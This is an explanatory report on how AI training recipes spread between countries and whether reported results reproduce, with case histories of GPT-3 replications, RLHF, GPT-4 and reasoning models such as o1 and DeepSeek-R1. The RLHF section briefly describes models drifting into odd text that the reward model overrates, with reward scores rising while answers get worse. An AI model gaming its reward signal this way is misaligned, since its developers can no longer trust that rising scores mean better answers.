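# How Frontier AI Training Techniques Spread Between Countries, and Whether Reported Results Can Be Reproduced

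## What a training recipe is and how it can travel

A training recipe is the full set of choices that produces an AI model: its architecture, its data, the objective it learns from, the order of the training stages, the numerical settings and the supporting software. New recipes usually work first in a few frontier laboratories, those whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Organisations in other countries then copy, rebuild, adapt or improve on the recipe. Researchers call this spread diffusion. The United States and China account for most known cases, but laboratories in the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, France, South Korea and elsewhere also take part, and techniques move in every direction.

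Ben Cottier argues in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of 2022 case studies published by Rethink Priorities, that diffusion affects who leads AI development, by what margin, and how many others could plausibly catch up. Diffusion is hard to measure, partly because a model's abilities can spread without the method that produced them.

### How developers train a language model

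A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The resulting base model holds most of the knowledge the finished system will have, but it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature.

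Many developers now add a middle stage. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and increased the amount the model can read at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and proposes defining it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data and is typically shorter than pretraining but longer than post-training. The stage is common in both China and the United States. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists the Chinese models Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 and the American model Composer 2 among the coding models trained with it.

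Post-training makes the base model follow instructions, reason, or act as an agent. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on people's comparisons of answers, and it scores new answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers.

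Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits problems with one checkable answer, so researchers in this field often use the AIME, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, each with a number as its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

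Distillation is a shortcut past much of this work. The developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### What a recipe contains besides its algorithm

The expanded version of DeepSeek's paper shows that much more went into the R1 result than group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm people tend to identify with the recipe. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same question.

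The order of stages mattered a good deal. R1-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, produced text that mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable worked examples. The company then ran reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, fine-tuned on the whole set, and ran reinforcement learning again. An early checkpoint scored only 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero, but the finished model scored 79.8%. An imitator who stopped at the early checkpoint might have concluded that the readable examples were a mistake.

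A single setting can change how well one algorithm appears to perform against another. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO, the older method it simplifies, on a mathematics test. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on its own running estimates of success rather than the final outcome. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO software, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ at 1.0 it came close to matching GRPO. A group that kept the default would have concluded that GRPO's advantage was much larger than the evidence supports.

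The recipe also includes the questions (about 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming, among others) and the software. DeepSeek built separate modules to generate answers, run reward models, check answers by rule and update the weights. Most of these modules clear their models out of GPU memory when they finish. This engineering was practically necessary because answers could run to 65,536 tokens.

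A recipe also includes failed attempts, since knowing about them saves others from repeating them. DeepSeek reports abandoning tree search and reward models that grade each reasoning step. Such disclosures are unusual. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) complains that published reports "only show what worked", and describes the company's own problems training a 3-billion-parameter model: a bug in the code that split the model across processors, a restart after a trillion tokens, and promising small experiments whose results did not hold at full scale.

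Most developers publish much less. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) sampled 40 technical reports, the documents in which developers describe their models. Twelve included the computing power used, two described the data mixture well enough for someone else to assemble it, and one included the mixture, token count and computing power. AI models classified the reports and agreed poorly on the data-mixture item, so the count of two is uncertain, but only a large error would change the overall finding.

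A model can be called "open" even if its training data and code are not public, because "open-weight" means only that anyone can download the trained parameters. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined 27 open-weight releases and found none that met its criteria for replicable pretraining data or for access to training code. *Puro-2B* (2026) uses "open-recipe" for the stricter practice of releasing data (or the means to reconstruct it), code and detailed configurations along with the weights. Two of the fullest examples come from outside the United States and China. The K2-Horizon team released 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss team, sets the standard that outsiders should be able to retrace every stage from released material.

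### Routes of diffusion

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities works with four mechanisms:

- Open publication: the original developers make something public, or permit it. The thing may be a paper, code, data or a trained model.
- Replication: someone trains a model from random starting values with an architecture identical to an existing one, and its performance lands within 2% of the original's on the same benchmarks. Cottier calls the 2% somewhat arbitrary.
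- Incremental research: someone makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery: two groups reach the same idea or result independently. Nothing travels here, but the possibility bears on how much a publication really sped anyone up.

Released weights and code fall under open publication in this scheme. They should be a separate category, because a downloaded model gives its user something quite different from a paper. The scheme should also include distillation, the movement of staff, and leaks or theft.

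The information a route carries matters more than the route's name. A paper carries an idea and perhaps the training settings. Even a demonstration alone can be enough for a strong laboratory. Cottier, for example, judged that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind mainly lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful.

Released code provides a working implementation, and developers rely on it heavily. Hugging Face says that Alibaba's first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3. *K2-Horizon* takes the dimensions of three of its models from Qwen3 and the layout of its sparse layers from a DeepSeek design. Designs have thus passed from American developers to Chinese ones, and from China to the Gulf. Staff who change employers bring less tangible knowledge of implementation, such as which runs failed and how the team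 debugged them. That knowledge is scarce, and Cottier estimated that a core team building a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more.

Downloading a model's weights or distilling its outputs can transfer a capability without the method that produced it. Anyone who downloads R1 gets its mathematical ability but learns little from the weights about how to reproduce it. In DeepSeek's own comparison, distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while one fine-tuned on roughly 800,000 samples generated with R1 scored 72.6%. Distillation can even happen by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain the base model contained many answers generated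 by OpenAI's models.

Leaks or theft could spread any of these things. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the case studies because they did not seem to have been relevant up to that point. That is weak evidence that they played no part, since successful theft is rarely discovered.

Multiple discovery is the hardest route to establish. DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1, the first reasoning model. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. Because Qwen2-Math-7B predates o1, the gain could not have come from o1's reasoning traces, but DeepSeek's researchers could still have taken a hint from OpenAI.

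### Four levels of reproduction

Machine-learning researchers use "reproducible" to mean several different things. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, applies it to repeating an experiment with the same data and tools. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses a related term, replicability, for a different team getting qualitatively similar results with its own code. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) sorts experiments by what the original investigators share, which can be a description alone or a description with code, data, or both. For frontier recipes, it helps to separate four levels of reproducibility by what the second team does.

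The cheapest way to check a reported result is re-testing, which means evaluating the released weights again under controlled conditions. A matching score confirms that the model performs as reported in that set-up, but doesn't show how it was trained. Reasons for a mismatch can include contamination, where the test questions were in the training data, and differences in test conditions. For example, R1 gets 79.8% on the 2024 AIME from single answers and 86.7% from a majority vote over many, and it performs worse when the prompt includes worked examples. Using questions published after a model's training helps with contamination. DeepSeek did this with 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, and R1 solved 75%.

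Re-running means executing the released code on the released data. If this reproduces the result, the release is complete enough to produce it, but the result may still be wrong. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that a rerun inherits any errors or biases in the original code and data. If the rerun does not reproduce the result, the release may be missing something, or different hardware and software or chance may have changed the outcome. Distinguishing these causes requires knowing how much results vary between runs, and Türkoğlu found that none of the 26 sampled reports from 2024 onward mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread.

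In rebuilding, a new team trains a new model from a published description and tries to get the reported result. This is the level closest to what most people imagine diffusion to be. Success shows that the description, together with what that team already knew, was enough. A less experienced team might still fail with the same document. A failure may mean that the team lacked the necessary knowledge, that the original claim was false, or that the result depended on an undisclosed detail such as PPO's λ.

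The most demanding level is to obtain the same effect on another base model or at another scale. Success is the best evidence that a technique is general, though failure shows a limit without discrediting the original result. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gains on the AIME, and the approach worked only when the company moved to models of 32 billion parameters and above. DeepSeek attributes this to capacity, but its own success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that size is only part of the explanation and that what a base model has already learned also matters. Similarly, the mathematics stage of the K2-Horizon team's recipe broke down on its smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, until the team alternated it with coding.

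### Four intervals, and why a capability lag is not one technique's travel time

Several different intervals start when a laboratory first announces a new capability, and writers often quote one as if it were another.

- To a rival's equal score. This is the capability lag for that pair of developers.
- To a public recipe, when somebody (not necessarily the first laboratory) publishes enough for others to work from.
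- To an independent rebuild, when a team with no part in the original gets the result from the published description.
- To routine use, when developers adopt the technique by default and no longer present it as news.

These intervals can differ by years or coincide. Cottier counts 7 months from GPT-3 until another developer had a better model, and 23 months until a successful explicit replication. For reasoning models, the first two intervals both ended four months after o1's launch, when DeepSeek's January 2025 release matched o1's AIME score and described a method.

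A capability lag can understate or overstate how long a technique takes to spread. A rival can match a score before it learns the technique, by distillation, by spending more on computing, or by using a different method. A rival may also understand the technique long before it matches the score, because it lacks the chips to use the technique at scale. The lag's starting date is unreliable too, since laboratories use methods before they announce them. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper by nine.

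Capability lag can be much shorter than the time a technique takes to spread. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory starts using a technique in January and announces the result in June. A foreign rival matches that result in September by distilling the new model, and an independent team first rebuilds the method the following March. The capability lag is three months, but the technique took nine months to spread from its announcement, or fourteen from its first use.

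### Kinds of evidence

No single source of evidence covers every route and every interval.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case histories | In what order did events happen, and what held followers back? | Few cases, and famous ones at that |
| Rebuilding experiments | Is the published description enough to get the result? | Failure has several possible causes |
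| Re-testing experiments | Does a reported score or gain hold under controlled conditions? | Silent on how the developer trained the model |
| Technical reports and released models | Which techniques did a developer adopt, and whom did it credit? | Developers choose what to disclose |
| Disclosure and career records | How much do laboratories publish, and where do their researchers go? | A job move does not show which knowledge moved |
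| Traces of training on a rival's outputs | Did a capability travel by distillation? | Similar outputs can come from shared web data |
| Benchmark comparisons | How far apart are two groups of developers in capability? | Cannot identify the route |
| Statistical studies | How much progress comes from shared methods, and how much from a laboratory's own? | Results depend on the model's assumptions and on incomplete data |

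## Case histories from GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could do tasks for which earlier models needed extra training. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access only through an API, which let customers send text to the model and receive its output, so an organisation that wanted its own such model had to train one. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities covers attempts to do so up to late 2022.

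### How long GPT-3 took to spread

Cottier began with a public database of machine-learning systems and kept the language models that had taken more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. To count as "GPT-3-like", a model also had to use its whole network for every token, which ruled out sparse designs that use only part of it. Thirteen models qualified by September 2022. Cottier examined nine models closely, including GPT-3. Two of the nine, PanGu-α from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, did not qualify, but Cottier included them because they appeared to have failed to reach GPT-3's level.

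The FLOP threshold is a rough stand-in for capability, since a developer can waste compute and a model above the threshold isn't necessarily capable. A common approximation puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens. For GPT-3 that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

DeepMind, in London, was the first to produce a better model than GPT-3. Its 280-billion-parameter Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, though DeepMind didn't announce it until a year later. An explicit replication took 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just met Cottier's definition of a replication (identical architecture and scores within 2%).

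| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The GPT-3 costs are very uncertain, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million for the final run. Most of the fall in cost came from better chips. As Cottier explained in a later discussion, OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, while Meta used the A100, which has about two and a half times the peak speed and more than twice the memory, at a similar rental price. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 21% for OpenAI, although developers may measure this differently.

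### Why computing power and expertise mattered most

According to Cottier, lack of access to computing power held followers back most, followed by lack of expertise in training large models. Cottier estimates the average project's total computing cost at 16 times its salaries (90% interval: 3 to 81) and 31 times the cost of gathering GPT-3's raw training data. The ideas were mostly public. In all nine cases the developers published details of the architecture, the training process and the numerical settings. They left some details out, and VentureBeat reported at the time that EleutherAI was working without some key details of GPT-3's architecture. But Cottier estimates that knowing all the settings saves only about 8% of the computing cost of a replication.

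Salaries understate how much expertise matters, because a skilled team gets more out of the same money. Cottier's rough model of this can be written as

useful training = budget × U ÷ (K × D × P)

P is the list price of computing per FLOP, and D is the fraction of that price the team actually pays. U is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the team achieves. K is the project's total computing divided by the computing used in the final run, so it grows with every failed attempt. Only the top laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 on $1 million in 2022, because a team would have needed its own cluster, about half of peak speed, and a final run that took at least half of its total computing. With $10 million, a team could have succeeded with rented chips, 30% of peak speed, and four-fifths of its computing used on experiments and failures. Cottier thought four people with a combined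 two years of full-time experience with billion-parameter models could do this, but such a group would rarely have $10 million unless it worked inside a large company or found a sponsor.

Google and DeepMind had the money and the people to build a model like GPT-3 but, as the previous section noted, they mainly lacked the conviction that it would be worth building. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Irving's move and GPT-3's publication both preceded the fastest catch-up in the study, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

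Smaller organisations benefited more from released tools. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, first published in 2019, is software for splitting one model across many chips. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B, the Israeli model Jurassic-1-Jumbo and the French-based BLOOM all used it. EleutherAI released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of tools, data and smaller models speeds the spread of a large model whose owner has released nothing. By the study's estimates, the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. Meta had more engineers to write its own code, which would explain the difference.

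### Followers outside the United States

Organisations in several countries announced models of GPT-3's size within 27 months.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | about 200 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | October 2021 | 245 billion |
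| Gopher | DeepMind, United Kingdom | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | December 2021 | 260 billion |
| OPT-175B | Meta, United States | May 2022 | 175 billion |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international project based in France | July 2022 | 176 billion |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | August 2022 | 130 billion |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to who had caught up. PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, using about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3. The developers may have run out of time or money, or hit a technical problem they could not fix.

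HyperCLOVA is harder to judge. Naver's announcement gave 560 billion training tokens, which implies more than twice GPT-3's compute, while one public database listed less than a tenth of that figure. Cottier gave even odds that HyperCLOVA was at least as powerful as GPT-3. English benchmarks also could not settle whether HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model, or the Chinese models matched GPT-3. The date when South Korea or China "reached GPT-3" is therefore uncertain by a year or more. GLM-130B, which works in both Chinese and English, is the clearest Chinese case. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by about nine on a set of varied reasoning tasks. Cottier suspected that these comparisons were somewhat selective but still thought GLM-130B was probably the better model.

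Outside the largest companies, these projects usually depended on computing power from outside organizations. French research agencies gave BLOOM computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. The government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory took part in PanGu-α and supplied computing for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The start-up Zhipu.AI paid for GLM-130B's training and sent staff to help evaluate it. AI21 Labs, which had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1, seems to have spent a large part of its funds on the model. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a GPT-3-like model alone; governments preferred to sponsor teams that already had the skills.

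### Whether 23 months measures ability

The 23-month gap is a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy, because few organisations wanted an exact copy. Nine GPT-3-like models came before OPT-175B, and all changed something: Gopher was larger, Jurassic-1 used a different token vocabulary, and the Asian models were built for other languages. Many of their developers could probably have replicated GPT-3 but had little reason to, because a near-copy brings less attention and fewer customers than something new.

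EleutherAI is the main exception. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) say in *EleutherAI* that the group's members founded it in July 2020 to create a public replication of GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, then offered the chips for a GPT-3-scale model free of charge. EleutherAI said the terms included releasing the weights publicly. The project ended in February 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on the model, describes it as the largest dense model with public weights at the time.

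Cottier counts EleutherAI's effort as a failed replication of GPT-3 and attributes the failure to a shortage of chips. EleutherAI's members describe stopping short of GPT-3's size as partly a choice. According to their history of the group, they trained large models because researchers needed direct access to something like GPT-3. By the end of 2022 other organisations had released models of that size, so the members turned to the research they had wanted the models for.

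Both accounts can be right about different periods. According to the same history, a global chip shortage stopped work on the larger model in 2021, well before anyone else had released one. Sid Black, the project's main contributor, gave Cottier a 40–50% chance that the team had the skills for a full replication and lacked only the computing power. Phang and colleagues report that the project was also short of labour because volunteers drifted away or delivered late. The chip shortage therefore explains why EleutherAI had no replica by early 2022, but its failure to build one later is much better explained by choice. The 23 months is the time that passed before an organisation with enough money, skill and interest in a close copy finished one, and a determined laboratory could perhaps have done it sooner.

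The 23-month figure depends on counting OPT-175B as a successful replication, which is doubtful. Cottier later wrote that, starting again, "I probably would not have classed OPT-175B as a successful replication." Without it, nobody had completed an explicit replication by the end of the study, and 23 months is a minimum.

A 2% margin is also very small compared with the effect of testing conditions. MMLU can be scored using the probability a model gives to either the letter of the right answer or the answer's full text. EleutherAI found that switching between these methods changed the results about as much as increasing a model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Meta could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one reading test when it ran the test through OpenAI's API. Some of the difference in scores between GPT-3 and any replica therefore comes from how the models were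 tested.

### Did late publication slow others?

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 was published four months late and Gopher nine months late. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing the paper, and DeepMind finished training Gopher twelve months before publishing its paper. Cottier subtracts three months from each gap to allow for evaluation and writing. If that work took five months, the delays would be two and seven months.

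The argument that the delays slowed other developers relies on how they reacted once GPT-3 was public. Nobody announced a comparable model for about a year. Since a project such as OPT-175B took under three months from start to trained model, most followers probably began only after seeing GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up scaling work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. If so, delaying the news of GPT-3 also delayed their work. The delay of the Gopher paper probably slowed other developers too, because the paper contained practical lessons about training at scale, but Cottier did not estimate by how much.

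Some evidence suggests a modest effect. DeepMind had started scaling before the GPT-3 paper. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. One OpenAI employee dismissed the delay as only months in conversation with the researcher Toby Shevlane.

The timing of public interest also suggests that the paper's publication date was not decisive. Searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about seven weeks after publication and jumped in mid-July 2020, when early API users posted examples of it writing working software. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the strongest accelerating factor, ahead of sponsored computing and open tools. China had the highest share of Google searches for GPT-3 of any region, about nine times the American share. Google is blocked in mainland China, so its users there are an unusual group, but technically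 minded people in China had clearly noticed GPT-3. If demonstrations did most to persuade other laboratories, a developer could slow them by delaying product access as well as a paper.

### RLHF after InstructGPT and ChatGPT

In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). ChatGPT, launched that November, used a similar method. The outline was public. With a reward model in place, the PPO algorithm adjusts the language model to increase

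r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises the model for drifting from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

According to EleutherAI's history, nobody in the open-source world was directly trying to build a model like InstructGPT in spring 2022. Louis Castricato, an EleutherAI researcher, founded CarperAI to do so, and the group released trlX, a library for RLHF. Companies moved quickly after ChatGPT's release. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot four months later, in March 2023, and listed RLHF among its methods. Public accounts of how to make RLHF work took longer to appear.

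One of the first detailed accounts was *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2023), from Fudan University in Shanghai. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models in English and Chinese and tested which parts of PPO kept training stable. They found that the reward model's score could keep rising while the answers got worse. Answer length, the model's confidence in its own text and its drift from the starting model were better signs of failure. Constraining that drift mattered most for stability. A team that implemented only the PPO equation could have missed most of the steps in Fudan's stable version, PPO-max. PPO-max penalized drift at every token, rescaled and clipped the rewards, and trained PPO's internal estimator of future reward before the main run began.

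*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts and lists more than 20 details that mattered. Some look trivial, such as the choice of padding token. Training software fills out short texts with padding tokens and ignores them when it calculates errors. Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding, so the software also ignores the real end of each text, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO compares the probability of an answer before and after each update, and dropout would change that probability even if the weights stayed the same.

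With these details in place, answer quality rose with model size, which supports OpenAI's claim about scaling. The team's 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, although their larger size gave them an advantage. Huang and colleagues started from Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI had released for research, so the rebuild is another product of Cottier's cascade.

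This open reproduction came three and a half years after OpenAI's original paper, and a year after Baidu put RLHF into a product. The date of a public reproduction is therefore a poor guide to when companies adopted a technique. Companies with experienced engineers could find the padding error themselves and had no reason to publish it. The same error could have delayed a university group for months, or led it to conclude wrongly that RLHF did not suit its model.

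### GPT-4 and the AlphaFold 2 comparison

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but withheld its size, architecture, data and training compute, an early sign of a wider change in publication policy. Other developers still had its demonstrated abilities and benchmark scores to aim at. The usual measure of how long they took to catch up is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

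The 14-month gap fits GPT-4, which would mean that a Chinese model passed it around May 2024. The technology news site The Decoder reported that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. So no rival passed GPT-4 for about 11 of the 14 months, and the first Chinese model to pass it came only around three months after the first American one. Most of the gap seems to reflect OpenAI's lead over all its rivals. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022, the Chinese gap would be about 21 months. None of these intervals shows when GPT-4's training methods spread, since a rival could pass its score with quite different methods.

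AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much faster followers can move when training is cheap. DeepMind demonstrated it at a prediction competition in late 2020 but published the full method only in July 2021. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts how a small academic team nearly reproduced the system within seven months. The team knew the general design, including its use of attention and end-to-end prediction, but not the exact architecture, training objective or training innovations. Its system, RoseTTAFold, came out on the same day as DeepMind's paper and scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2.

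RoseTTAFold failed Cottier's 2% standard, but it was a useful substitute for many biologists. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, around half of AlphaFold 2's and less than a two-hundredth of GPT-3's. Because training took so little computing power, the university team could work from hints and make mistakes, which supports Cottier's view that computing power was the main obstacle for language models. Protein prediction also had a public competition with an agreed score, so the team could see how close it was. The last ten points of that score were harder to recover from hints. A full rebuild came later, after DeepMind had published the method, when the OpenFold project retrained AlphaFold 2 with some computing help from EleutherAI.

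## Case history of reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in a long chain of text, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek matched its AIME score a little over four months later. As with protein prediction, followers had hints about the method and a public test with an agreed score. Several also published guesses about how o1 worked, so readers can compare them with the recipe DeepSeek later described.

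### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) accompanied the release of o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model. It attributed o1's gains to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. Two charts showed o1's AIME accuracy rising with computing power, whether OpenAI used it for reinforcement learning or to let the model think longer about each problem. With one answer per problem, o1 scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, o1-preview scored 44.6%, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, scored 9.3%.

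OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, training questions, reward rules or model size. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor chains that training had not altered, and "competitive advantage". Raw chains would have been excellent training material for a rival. OpenAI did publish several as examples, which outsiders studied closely.

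Other details in the announcement suggested that o1 depended on searching among many candidate answers. Its AIME score rose to 93% when OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. A version trained for a programming olympiad also generated many candidate programs and submitted a selection. OpenAI presented both as additions to the basic model, but it was reasonable to suspect that training used a similar search.

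### Early guesses

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University published its first attempt to replicate o1, *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), within a month of the model's release. The team built trees of reasoning steps, used a reward model to grade each step, and turned paths through the trees into long texts that included wrong turns and corrections. Training on these texts, which the team called "journey learning", beat training on correct solutions alone by about eight percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The experiment used 327 training examples and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from DeepSeek. The team did not expect to match o1, but it thought it had found the most important component.

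In November the same group reported a much simpler method. For the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected tens of thousands of long solutions through OpenAI's API and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on them. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for the smaller o1-mini. That one-problem margin is the basis for the claim in the paper's title that the model surpassed o1-preview. OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview was 44.6%, or an average of 13.4 problems, slightly more than the new model solved. The comparison also gives no score for Qwen2.5-Math-72B before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from o1. Still, a university group had roughly matched o1-preview on this test in ten weeks without learning how OpenAI trained it.

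Companies were working just as quickly but disclosing less. On 20 November DeepSeek previewed R1-Lite and reported a score of 52.5% on the AIME, higher than o1-preview's. Moonshot, a Beijing company, had announced its k0-math model a few days earlier, and at the end of the month Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, which scores 50.0% on the AIME. Huang and colleagues used a 100-point transparency checklist to grade seven attempts to replicate o1. R1-Lite got 20 points and k0-math 16, all for describing their evaluations and none for data or method. The group gave the second part of its own attempt 79 points, although it had decided not to disclose its distillation fully because of OpenAI's terms of use.

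Researchers still took the search hypothesis seriously in December 2024. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a roadmap with four parts: a starting model that already shows habits such as checking its work, a reward, search, and learning from what the search finds. The last two parts were modeled on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which looked ahead through possible moves and trained itself on the results. The paper also identified six reasoning habits in the examples that OpenAI published.

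A month later, DeepSeek's results supported much of this roadmap, but not its use of search. DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in AlphaGo Zero, but could not get it to keep improving the model. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a Go game, and when DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to judge unfinished answers, and that model proved hard to train. DeepSeek's results show that a developer could reach o1's score without search, but OpenAI may still have used search to train o1, since it has not published its method.

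### R1-Zero and the four stages of R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with downloadable weights, a licence that let others train on its outputs, and a report on the method. A day later, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) observed that reasoning research had until then lacked a clear founding paper. The newsletter's author worked on the Allen Institute's Tulu 3. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December. DeepSeek took o1's score from OpenAI's reports because the API was hard to reach from mainland China, so the scores do not come from one controlled test.

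R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, was the release's main scientific contribution. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) reports that the frequency of words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" in the model's output rose five- to sevenfold over about 10,000 training steps. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

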